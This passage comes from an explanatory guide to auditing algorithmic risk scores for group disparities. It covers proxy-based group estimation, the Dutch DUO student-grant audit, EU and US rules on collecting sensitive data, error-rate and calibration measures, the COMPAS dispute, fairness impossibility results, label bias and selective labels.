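Suppose names and addresses divide the agency's claims into two sets. The first has 2,000 claims, each with a 60% probability of coming from group B. The second has 8,000, each with a 10% probability. Suppose these probabilities are exactly right, so the sets contain 1,200 and 800 claims from group B. The system flags 520 claims in the first set and 920 in the second.

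The simplest method assigns each claimant to the most likely group. All 2,000 claims in the first set then count as B, with 26% flagged, and all 8,000 in the second count as A, with 11.5% flagged. The estimated gap is 14.5 percentage points, while the true gap is 12 (24% minus 12%). The estimate is wrong because the auditor has in effect compared two sets of addresses, and 800 claims from each group are counted in the other. Requiring more certainty, such as a probability of 80%, would not help because it would leave nobody in group B.

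The alternative is to count every claim towards both groups, in proportion to its probabilities:

- Group B: (0.6 × 520 + 0.1 × 920) / 2,000 = 20.2%
- Group A: (0.4 × 520 + 0.9 × 920) / 8,000 = 13.0%

Now the estimated gap is 7.3 points, well below the true gap. Weighting splits the flags in each set as if the system flagged A and B claims equally often, but it flagged 30% of B claims and 20% of A claims in the first set, and 15% of B claims and 11% of A claims in the second.

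Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out the size of this error. Weighting understates a group's rate by the average covariance, within each set, between belonging to the group and being flagged, divided by the group's share of the population. With two groups, the covariance in a set is the B share times the A share times the difference between their rates. For group B the error is

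[0.2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × (30% − 20%) + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (15% − 11.1%)] / 0.2 = 3.8 points

which is the difference between 24% and 20.2%. If group B fared better than group A within each set, the covariance would be negative and weighting would overstate the gap.

Each method can err in either direction. The next table shows three ways the same 1,440 flags could be distributed. The true rates are 24% and 12% in every row.

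| Flagged in the first set | Flagged in the second set | True gap | Gap by likeliest group | Gap by weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 920 | 12 | 14.5 | 7.3 |
| 384 | 1,056 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 800 | 640 | 12 | 32 | 16 |

In the second row, the system flags 24% of B claims and 12% of A claims in both sets. Within each group, the flag rate doesn't depend on where people live, so putting people in the wrong group shrinks the measured gap. In the third row, flags depend mostly on address, and within each set the system flags B claims less often than A claims, so both methods exaggerate the gap.

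Chen and colleagues tried both methods on US mortgage applications, using location as the proxy for race. Assigning people to a group generally overstated the gap, by an amount that depended heavily on the cut-off, while weighting tended to understate it. An auditor who reports only one of the two figures should at least say whether it is likely to be too high or too low.

### The range of gaps that fit the data

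Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2022), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, calculate every gap consistent with the data instead of a single figure. In the first row of the table, the first set contains 1,200 B claims and 800 A claims, so anywhere from 0 to all 520 of its flags could belong to group B. In the second set, anywhere from 0 to 800 of the 920 flags could. Group B therefore has between 0 and 1,320 flags in total, which means the system could flag group B anywhere from 18 percentage points less often than group A to 64.5 points more often.

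That range is useless, but it accurately reflects what these names and addresses can establish. Narrowing it would require better proxies rather than more claims of the same kind. If the first set were 90% group B and the second 2.5%, and the flags stayed the same, group B would have between 320 and 720 of the flags and the gap would be between 2 and 27 points. The auditor could then say that the system flags group B more often, but not how much more.

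The range also narrows if the auditor has good reason to assume that, within each set, the system flags B claims at least as often as A claims. The weighted estimate of 7.3 points is then the smallest possible gap.

In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) instead assume that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share the other recorded characteristics. Any difference in outcomes between surnames in one neighbourhood must then come from race. Suppose that 20% of the people there with one surname belong to group B, and the system flags 14% of everyone with that surname. For another surname, 80% belong to group B and the system flags 20%. The only rates that fit both surnames are 12% for group A and 22% for group B. This method avoids the error in weighting, but it would mislead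 an auditor if staff reacted to foreign-sounding names, or if a surname were more common in a poorer community within group B.

### Counts from a statistics office

In some countries, another office holds the missing data. The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, had no record of its students' family origins. Between 2012 and 2023, it checked whether students who received a grant for living away from home actually lived away from home. A formula gave each student a risk score based on type of education, age, and distance from their parents' address. Staff then worked down the list by score and chose whom to check.

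Journalists suspected that DUO's checks fell mostly on students with a migration background. The early evidence rested on surnames and estimates, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). The consultancy PwC compared migration figures by postcode and could conclude only that nobody could be fully certain DUO had treated similar cases the same way.

DUO then turned to Statistics Netherlands, which has data on where people and their parents were born. In May 2024 the office supplied figures on the origins of more than 300,000 grant recipients, as counts for 1,401 groups, such as students of a certain age in a certain type of education, or students whom staff had picked for a check. The auditors did not receive any individual's origin. The non-profit Algorithm Audit analysed the figures. Its report, *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024),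 compares students of Dutch origin with those of non-European background, meaning students who were born outside Europe or have a parent who was.

| Stage, for students with grants in February 2014 | Rate for non-European background, relative to Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| Formula classed the student as high risk | 2.0 times |
| Staff selected the student for a check | 6.2 times |
| Student had a home visit that found no misuse | 3.0 times |

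Students of non-European background made up 22% of recipients, 36% of those the formula classed as high risk, and 63% of the 2,810 whom staff selected. The gap therefore grew further when staff made their selections. Even among students classed as high risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those of non-European background. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice in individual officials, but noted that their instructions could produce the same effect, for example by ruling out visits to student houses.

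The counts also show how a formula without any data on origin could disadvantage one group. The formula added risk for vocational courses, and students of non-European background made up 63% of those in the lowest levels of vocational education but 13% of those at university. It also added risk for living near one's parents, and these students made up 42% of those living within a kilometre of their parents but 11% of those more than 50 kilometres away. Age worked slightly in their favour, because they were older on average and the formula added risk for younger students.

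In 2019 the formula classed students of non-European background as high risk 0.9 times as often as students of Dutch origin. Many students who had migrated themselves were classed as "unknown" because DUO did not have their parents' address. Staff still selected students of non-European background 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin. An audit of the high-risk label alone would have missed this disparity.

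Because the figures covered all recipients, Algorithm Audit did not have to estimate anyone's origin or allow for sampling error. But the office rounded counts to the nearest ten, withheld those for groups smaller than ten, and classed the grandchildren of migrants as Dutch. The auditors also could not tell whether one group misused the grant more often, because DUO had looked much harder at some students than at others and its random sample was too small. Holstege and colleagues report that the government apologised in March 2024, before the official figures arrived, and later announced €61 million in compensation.

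### What auditors lose when the data are thinned out

Auditors who receive grouped counts can study only the groups they asked for. Individual records allow more analysis but put privacy at greater risk, so organisations often remove or alter data before sharing them. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits to see how much this harms them. They used two public US datasets, one on 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and another on the health insurance of 221,702 low-income people in New York. In each, they trained a predictive model on 70% of the records, measured its racial gap on the remaining 30%, and then degraded those records to see whether an auditor would still find the same gap. They repeated this over 100 random splits.

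The simulated auditors had one of three levels of access. Some received only each group's counts of right and wrong predictions. Others had individual records and the model's predictions. The rest had the records but not the predictions, so they had to build a copy of the model from a description of its type and settings.

Grouped counts were the most reliable. Zaccour and colleagues added random noise to them, a technique called differential privacy that makes it hard to tell whether any one person is in the data. The measured gaps stayed accurate unless the noise was extreme or the sample had fewer than about 5,000 people.

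Individual records were more fragile:

- **Smaller samples.** When the model's true racial gap was 7 points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, pointed to the wrong group as the disadvantaged one.
- **Missing features.** Removing one important feature could mislead the auditor, usually by making a large gap look smaller. An auditor who has no list of the model's features may not notice that one is missing.
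- **Uneven gaps in the records.** Deleting just 1% of the values of the top five features, for the disadvantaged group only, pushed 28% of the estimates outside the range that complete data gave. For auditors who had to copy the model, the figure was 75%.
- **Synthetic data.** These are artificial records that a program generates to resemble real ones. Wherever there was a gap, they made it look smaller. One widely used generator, PrivBayes, made the groups look equal whatever the truth was.

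Copying the model worked about as well as having its predictions, provided the auditor had far more data. In the parole case, the auditor needed a sample about 160% larger.

These conditions were favourable because the simulated auditors always knew each person's race and true outcome, which real auditors often don't, and each test introduced only one or two faults. The researchers also created the large gaps artificially by reassigning people's race.

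### What the law lets auditors collect

European law has long forbidden discrimination by ethnicity while also restricting the data that would reveal it. The AI Act originally made a narrow exception, letting providers (the companies that develop AI systems) use special-category data to find and correct bias in high-risk systems.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, widened the exception and moved it to a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may use such data when this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, limit re-use, keep the data secure and delete them once they have corrected the bias. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the permission extends to organisations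 that use high-risk systems, and to the providers and users of other AI systems, where bias could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

The simulations by Zaccour and colleagues are relevant to the condition about other data. If synthetic records hide gaps, a provider has a good argument that it needs the real ones. The article does not require a provider to make that argument, however, because it creates no duty to look for bias. It also does not name outside auditors, so a campaign group with no contract would need some other legal basis.

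The US government may soon collect less data on race and sex. Since 1966, larger private employers have had to report the race and sex of their workforce to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) each year. In July 2026 the commission proposed to abolish these reports and similar ones from unions, schools and local governments. It argued that employers must classify people by race for these reports even when nobody has alleged discrimination, which may violate the Constitution, and that the reports may encourage employers to favour minorities to avoid enforcement. The commission would still request such data when investigating a complaint.

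The EEOC also intends to repeal separate federal rules that require employers to keep records from which someone could work out the effect of a hiring test, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026). Repealing these rules may matter more to auditors than ending the annual reports, which count employees and so can't show what share of a group's applicants an employer turned down. Together, the record-keeping and reporting rules have been the legal basis on which employers ask applicants and staff about race and sex. Both sets of rules remain in force until the commission completes the repeal, and some states have reporting rules of their own.

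A practical weakness of the EEOC's position is that rejected applicants see only their own rejection. Without figures for other applicants, they have little reason to suspect a pattern and file the complaint that would produce the data.

The privacy objection is stronger, because a list of people's ethnicity or religion can leak, and an organisation that collects it to prevent discrimination could later use it to discriminate. Inferring ethnicity from names avoids a questionnaire, but it labels people without asking them, and often wrongly. National Law Review reported that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities advised that sensitive data should be used to counter bias only when strictly necessary, within a clearly defined scope and under robust safeguards. The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the use be "necessary", but the Parliament and member states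 restored the stricter test.

The usual reply is that not knowing people's origins doesn't prevent discrimination against them. DUO did not know its students' origins, yet its checks fell disproportionately on one group for more than ten years before the government acknowledged it. The Dutch audit also addressed much of the objection in practice, because the statistics office kept the sensitive records and released only counts. A country without such records would have to collect them first. Even in the Netherlands, the audit could not assess the smallest groups, because the office withheld their counts to protect the people in them.

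## How are a system's mistakes measured for each group?

The four cells for each group in the invented fraud check are enough to compare the groups on every common error measure. In a real audit, the recorded outcomes may be wrong, or the groups may be too small to rule out chance as the reason for a difference, but neither problem arises here.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: fraudulent claims, out of all claims | 800 / 8,000 = 10% | 400 / 2,000 = 20% |
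| False positive rate: flagged claims, out of legitimate ones | 480 / 7,200 = 6.7% | 240 / 1,600 = 15% |
| False negative rate: missed claims, out of fraudulent ones | 320 / 800 = 40% | 160 / 400 = 40% |
| Precision: fraudulent claims, out of flagged ones | 480 / 960 = 50% | 240 / 480 = 50% |
| Fraudulent claims, out of those left alone | 320 / 7,040 = 4.5% | 160 / 1,520 = 10.5% |

The system has the same precision and false negative rate for both groups, but its false positive rate is higher for group B, where an honest claimant is 2.25 times as likely to come under suspicion as in group A.

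*Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023) sorts measures of a system's mistakes into two families. Separation measures, such as the false positive and false negative rates, compare how often the system flags people from different groups who have the same true outcome. Sufficiency measures, such as precision, compare the true outcomes of people from different groups who received the same score or decision. An honest claimant needs a separation measure to know how likely she is to be flagged, while an investigator needs precision to know how much to suspect a flagged claimant.

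Papers use these names inconsistently, so it helps to check the formula. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) divides wrong flags by everyone in the group and calls the result a false positive rate. By that definition, the rates here would be 6% and 12%, and the ratio would fall from 2.25 to 2. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) studies software that predicts which students will struggle, and it treats predicted success as the "positive" result. A false positive there is a struggling student who is predicted to succeed and so isn't flagged for help.

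### Choosing a measure by the harm

Suppose the same table described a hospital programme, with "fraudulent" replaced by "needs extra care" and "flagged" by "offered it". A false positive would be a patient who gets a nurse's visit without needing one, and a false negative would be a sick patient sent home without help. False negatives would matter most, and their rate is 40% in both groups. An auditor could reasonably worry about the fraud system but not the hospital programme, even though the numbers are the same.

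In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) choose measures for clinical models by asking who reads the score, when, what they do next, and what harm each kind of error causes. For a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital, they prioritize missed cases, because a false alarm mostly wastes staff time. They do the same for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, where an hour's delay in treatment can be fatal. They compare missed cases at a fixed alarm rate, which is sensible because any system can miss fewer patients by raising more alarms.

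The same questions work outside medicine.

| Decision | Error that hurts the person most | Compare first |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate or detain someone | Acting against a person without the predicted outcome | False positive rate |
| Offer extra care | Leaving out a person who needs it | False negative rate |
| Lend or hire | Refusing a person who would repay or do the job well | Share of such people refused |
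| Give a doctor a risk score to interpret | A score that means different things for different patients | Calibration |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes similar pairings for detention, screening and clinical scores. The important error in lending can be a false positive or a false negative, depending on whether the model predicts default or repayment, so it is safer to describe the error in words.

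Two groups can have the same error rate but suffer different amounts of harm. If a bank wrongly refuses 10% of good borrowers in each group, but one group needs a week to get a refusal overturned and the other needs six months, the second group bears a much heavier burden. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) therefore multiplies the rate of wrongful refusals by the average effort needed to overturn one.

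### Why the measures cannot all match

Making every measure equal across groups is usually impossible, for reasons that take only a little algebra to explain. In what follows, p is a group's base rate, PPV is its precision (positive predictive value), FPR and FNR are its false positive and false negative rates, and N is the number of claims.

1. The group has p × N fraudulent claims. The system catches a share 1 − FNR of them, which makes p × N × (1 − FNR) correct flags.
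2. A share PPV of all flags is correct and the rest are wrong, so each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones.
3. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing by the group's (1 − p) × N legitimate claims gives the false positive rate, and N cancels:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A this is 0.111 × 1 × 0.6, or 6.7%, and for group B it is 0.25 × 1 × 0.6, or 15%.

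Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to show that the three measures conflict. If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are the same for both, so the false positive rates must differ whenever the base rates do. All three measures can still be equal if the system makes no wrong flags in either group. This is true of perfect prediction, and of a very cautious system that flags only cases certain to be fraud and misses the same share of fraud in each group. The measures can also be equal for a system that catches no fraud, though such a system is useless.

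The agency therefore has to choose which measure to leave unequal. Suppose it wants to lower group B's false positive rate to 6.7%. If it keeps precision at 50%, the false negative rate in group B must rise from 40% to 73%, and the system will catch 107 of the group's frauds instead of 240. If it keeps the false negative rate at 40%, precision in group B must rise to 69%. The agency would need better information about group B to do this, because setting separate thresholds on the existing scores will not usually achieve both error rates at once.

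### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, and judges in parts of the United States consult it when deciding whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used a public records request to get the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters kept only the people scored before trial, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and checked whether they were arrested again within two years. They counted a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction of reoffending.

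| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Precision | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica and Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, read the same table correctly but reached opposite conclusions about whether the tool was biased. ProPublica concluded that it was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a higher-risk label. Northpointe replied that it was unbiased, because the label was right about equally often for both groups.

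ProPublica stood by its findings and added that COMPAS had put 59% of Black defendants in the higher-risk category, while 51% were rearrested. For white defendants, the figures were 35% and 39%. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because the share of people in the category depends on the cutoff score. With a high enough cutoff, that share would be below the rearrest rate for both groups.

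Within months, four groups of researchers had independently shown that no formula could satisfy both sides, as ProPublica reported in *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. With base rates of 51% and 39% and similar precision, the error rates had to differ. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. The identity splits this ratio into factors of 1.63 from the base rates, 1.38 from the larger share of Black reoffenders that COMPAS flagged, and 0.85 from its slightly higher precision for Black defendants.

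When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as higher risk, the false positive rate was still 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. Differences in criminal record did not fully explain the gap. Chouldechova found that, among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

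*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had made an error in building its dataset, which inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also distorts precision, but it hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's central finding still holds.

The mathematics did not determine which measure should be given up. Chouldechova tried reinterpreting the scores so that COMPAS was wrong equally often about both groups. ProPublica reported that precision stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. Broward County said it had not changed how it used the tool.

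### Calibration by group

Precision combines everyone above the threshold into one figure. Calibration is a finer measure of whether people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. Suppose the fraud system gives each claim one of four scores, meant as a probability of fraud, and flags anything above 30%.

| Score | Group A: claims | Group A: fraudulent | Group B: claims | Group B: fraudulent |
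|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6,800 | 272 | 900 | 36 |
| 20% | 240 | 48 | 620 | 124 |
| 40% | 480 | 192 | 240 | 96 |
| 60% | 480 | 288 | 240 | 144 |

These scores are perfectly calibrated. Of the claims that score 40%, for example, 40% are fraudulent in each group.

A calibration chart plots the score along the bottom and the observed rate of the outcome up the side, with a line for each group. If the lines coincide, a given score corresponds to the same observed rate in every group. If one group's line lies below the other's, its members have the outcome less often than other people with the same score, so a shared threshold is harsher on them. If the score is meant to be a probability, the lines should also follow the diagonal.

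At each COMPAS score, Black and white defendants reoffend at roughly the same rate, but men and women do not. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) showed this difference between men and women with data from Broward County. Fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men, and women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A judge who detained everyone with a score of 7 or higher would therefore detain women who were no riskier than some of the men who were released. Wisconsin addresses this by using separate tools for men and women, taking sex into account so that equally risky people are treated alike.

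Auditors often reduce the chart to one number, the expected calibration error, which is the average distance between predicted and observed rates, weighted by how many people have each score. Roy and colleagues also report the largest distance, which the average can hide. If only 72 of group B's 240 claims at 40% were fraudulent, the observed rate would be 30%, ten points below the predicted rate. The average error would be just 1.2 points because those claims are 12% of the group, but they are just above the threshold, where a wrong score does the most damage.

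A calibrated score can still discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants and scores everyone by postcode alone, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each area default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated, but creditworthy people in poor areas still get no loans. Similarly, the fraud agency could give every claim in group B a score of 20%. The scores would be accurate on average, but a threshold of 15% would flag all 2,000 of the group's claims, including the 900 that a more detailed model had scored at 4%.

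### The theorem for scores

Since the COMPAS argument was partly about where to draw the line, one might hope to avoid the conflict by dropping the line and judging the scores themselves. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this does not work. They set three conditions:

- Within each group, a score of 40% means a 40% chance of the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
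- People without the outcome have the same average score in each group.
- People with the outcome have the same average score in each group.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Let x be the average score of legitimate claims and y the average score of fraudulent ones. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to its base rate, so (1 − p) × x + p × y = p. Rearranged, this is

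x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too. The only exception is when every fraudulent claim scores 100% and every legitimate one scores 0%, because the left side is then 0 / 0 and doesn't determine p. In the invented example, legitimate claims average 7.4% in group A and 15.6% in group B, and fraudulent claims average 33.8% and 37.8%.

Kleinberg and colleagues showed that scores can nearly meet all three conditions only when base rates are nearly equal across groups or prediction is nearly perfect. The result also applies to scores that people assign without a computer.

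### Why a good ranking is not enough

Vendors often report the AUC (area under the curve), which measures how well scores rank people. In fraud detection, for example, a group's AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fraudulent claim from that group has a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

The AUC, calculated from the table of scores, is 0.79 for group A and 0.80 for group B. The system ranks group B's claims slightly better, but it wrongly flags more than twice as large a share of honest claimants in group B as in group A. The AUC doesn't reflect this difference because it compares claims only within the same group and ignores the threshold. If the agency added 15 points to every score in group B, neither the order of the group's claims nor its AUC would change. But the 620 claims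 at 20% would move above the threshold, and the group's false positive rate would rise from 15% to 46%.

A difference in AUC between groups matters when a programme helps the people with the highest scores. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that groups whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores. Few of their members reach the top of the list, so these groups can miss out on help even if their members need it as often as everyone else.

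### Do unequal error rates show unfairness?

Corbett-Davies and Goel think error rates are a poor test of discrimination. They would ask whether the decision-maker holds everyone to the same standard, and they base that standard on the costs. Suppose a fraud check costs £300, counting staff time and the claimant's delay, and stopping a fraud is worth £1,000. A check is then worthwhile when the chance of fraud is at least 30%, whoever made the claim. The invented agency follows this rule exactly. Its false positive rates differ because 15% of group B's legitimate claims score above 30%, compared with 6.7% of group A's.

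Equalising the rates would mean holding the groups to different standards. If the agency raised group B's threshold to 50%, the false positive rate would fall to 6.0%, close to group A's. But it would then check a claim from group A with a 40% chance of fraud and ignore a claim from group B with the same chance. It would also miss 64% of the fraud in group B. Corbett-Davies and Goel did the same exercise for violent reoffending in Broward County, assuming 25% was the right threshold for detention. Equalising false positive rates required a stricter threshold for white defendants (17%) than for Black defendants (31%). They argue that this could hurt Black communities as well, because the victims of a released defendant often live nearby.

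A group's false positive rate can also fall without the system improving. When Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately made the predictions for Black defendants less precise, the false positive rate fell, and it matched the white rate once the scores were barely better than guesswork. Adding legitimate claims that aren't flagged also lowers the rate. If group B had to file 1,600 more such claims, its false positive rate would halve to 7.5%, but the same 240 people would still be wrongly flagged.

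*Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) argues that equal false positive rates have nothing to do with fairness. Suppose a county gave money to defendants at high risk of rearrest. Equal rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants, so fewer of them would get the money. This is a good argument against applying the measure mechanically. It is less convincing against using the measure where being flagged is a burden, since nobody who chose a measure by the harm each error causes would pick the false positive rate for a cash grant.

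An auditor who finds a gap in false positive rates should check the base rates, calibration and thresholds before concluding that the system holds one group to a stricter standard, because the gap alone does not prove this. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) gives similar advice about gaps in selection rates.

A gap in false positive rates still burdens people even when it has an innocent explanation. Suppose each flag delays payment by 30 days. An honest claimant then waits an average of 2 extra days in group A and 4.5 in group B. In Chouldechova's general formula, the difference in average penalty among people without the outcome is the size of the penalty times the difference in false positive rates. The base rate does not appear in it. Nathan Srebro, a computer scientist who helped develop the idea of equal error rates, told ProPublica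 that when error rates are unequal, one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm. Honest claimants in group B did not commit the fraud that raised their group's base rate, but in the agency's data they look more like the people who did.

The law review article *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* takes a middle position. It argues that precision bears on what a decision-maker should believe about a person, while fairness is mostly about how to act. It treats unequal error rates as a reason to suspect biased data or a system that compounds an earlier injustice, but not as unfair in themselves. Its preferred measure is the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. COMPAS made 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants and about 0.8 among white defendants. In the invented fraud check, the ratio is 1.5 for both groups, so comparing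 counts reveals no disparity, although comparing the ratio of the two error rates would.

The article's main remedy is greater accuracy, which the identity shows can reduce the gap in false positive rates without eliminating it. If the agency raised precision to 80% in both groups and still missed 40% of fraud, the false positive rates would fall to 1.7% and 3.75%. Group B's honest claimants would still be 2.25 times as likely to be flagged as Group A's, but the gap would shrink from 8.3 percentage points to 2.1. The agency could also reduce the harm from each flag without changing the model. Cutting the delay from 30 days to 3 would reduce the difference in the average wait from two and a half days to six hours.

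## What if the recorded outcomes are themselves wrong for some groups?

Every error rate compares decisions with labels, the recorded outcomes treated as the truth. So far, the invented benefits agency's labels have all been correct. Suppose instead that 100 of the 400 frauds it recorded in group B were honest mistakes on a form, and that the system had flagged 60 of those 100 claims.

| Group B | According to the records | In reality |
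|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 400 of 2,000 | 300 of 2,000 |
| Precision | 240 / 480 = 50% | 180 / 480 = 37.5% |
| False positive rate | 240 / 1,600 = 15% | 300 / 1,700 = 17.6% |
| False negative rate | 160 / 400 = 40% | 120 / 300 = 40% |

The system has the same precision for both groups when measured against the recorded outcomes. But if group A's labels are correct, half of the system's flags in group A are right, compared with only three in eight in group B. Group B's false negative rate does not change when its labels are corrected, because a quarter of the recorded frauds were mistakes among both flagged and unflagged claims. An auditor could not detect the problem by recalculating these rates from the agency's file, and a model retrained on the file would learn to flag people who make that mistake.

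Labels can be wrong for one group because the organisation records something other than what it cares about, because the people recording it are biased, or because nobody checks the people the system passed over.

### Cost in place of illness

In the 2010s, many American hospitals and insurers used commercial software to choose patients for programmes that gave extra help to people with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one such product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the theory that sicker people cost more. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme.

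The software predicted cost well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so an auditor who checked only calibration against cost would have passed it. The researchers also compared the scores with illness. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. A count of diagnoses depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor, so the researchers also looked at blood pressure, blood sugar and other test results. These also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

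The reason was that the health system spent less on Black patients, by about $1,800 a year among people with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers attributed this gap to Black patients' poorer access to care and to differences in how doctors treated them.

To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. Retraining a model would not necessarily produce as large an increase. When the researchers trained their own models, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top-scoring group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They also worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health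 and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

The COMPAS dispute had a similar weakness. ProPublica and Northpointe both judged the scores by new arrests, since nobody has a full record of new crimes. If police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same offence, arrest data exaggerate the difference in reoffending between the two groups.

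### When the label is someone's opinion

A record of fraud, unlike a record of an arrest, depends on an official's guess about what the claimant intended. When a claimant has given wrong information or failed to report a change, DWP records the overpayment as fraud if there is "a suspicion of fraudulent intent" and as claimant error if it believes there was none, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). The same undeclared payslip can get either label. An official who finds foreign claimants evasive will record more fraud among them, even if they make the same mistakes as everyone else.

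Experts can disagree about these labels even when they have all the paperwork. DWP classes some overpayments as claimant error because people misreported income from other benefits. The National Audit Office has objected since 2018-19 that DWP already had that income on record, so the error was the department's.

An auditor can test for biased labelling by giving a sample of closed cases to new reviewers, with names and nationalities removed. If the invented agency did this with 40 of group B's 400 recorded frauds, it should find about 10 mistakes. The method works less well if the first official collected only evidence that pointed to fraud, because the new reviewers will see nothing else. Successful appeals are another clue, though they don't reveal mistakes that nobody appealed.

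### Outcomes that nobody checked

Most agencies investigate only the claims they flag. If the invented agency did the same, it would know that 480 of group A's 960 flagged claims and 240 of group B's 480 were fraudulent, but not how many of the other 8,560 claims were. This problem is called **selective labels**. Banks have it too, because they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

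Auditors can still calculate precision, which uses only flagged claims, but not the false positive or false negative rates. If they count every unchecked claim as legitimate, the system appears to miss no fraud, and the measured base rates fall from 10% and 20% to 6% and 12%.

Selective labels can also make groups with the same fraud rate look different. Suppose two groups make 1,000 claims each and 10% are fraudulent in both. If the agency randomly checks 300 claims from one group and 100 from the other, it will find about 30 frauds in the first and 10 in the second. A model trained on those records, with unchecked claims counted as legitimate, will rate the first group as about three times as risky, which will lead the agency to check even more of that group's claims.

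The agency can fix this by checking some unflagged claims at random. If it checks one in ten, it will look at 704 claims from group A and find about 32 frauds, and at 152 from group B and find about 16. Each checked claim represents ten unflagged claims, so the estimates of missed fraud are 320 and 160, which fills in all four cells of the table. An auditor who skipped this multiplication and pooled the random checks with the flagged claims would conclude that the system missed 32 of 512 frauds in group A, or 6%, when it missed 40%.

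These random checks would put 808 honest claimants through an investigation, more than the 720 whom the system wrongly flagged, so an agency might reasonably check fewer. It could still check a larger share of the smaller group, whose estimate here depends on just 16 frauds. Random checks also don't correct biased labels if the same officials judge the extra cases.

### The outcome test and its blind spot

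An auditor without random checks can still use the **outcome test**, which compares how often each group's flags turn out to be correct. The economist Gary Becker proposed the idea for bank lending. If a bank demands more of minority applicants than of others, the minority borrowers it accepts should default less often.

For a fraud check, the reasoning is that an agency will be wrong more often about a group it flags on weaker evidence. Suppose the invented agency secretly lowered the threshold for group B from 30% to 15%, with all the labels correct again. It would flag another 620 claims, each with a 20% chance of fraud. Only 364 of group B's 1,100 flags (33%) would then be correct, compared with 50% in group A, so the test would detect the double standard.

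The test can also indicate bias when an agency treats everyone alike. In the next example, the agency checks every claim with at least a 30% chance of fraud, whatever the claimant's age.

| | Younger claimants | Older claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Checked claims with a 40% chance of fraud | 100 | 300 |
| Checked claims with an 80% chance of fraud | 300 | 100 |
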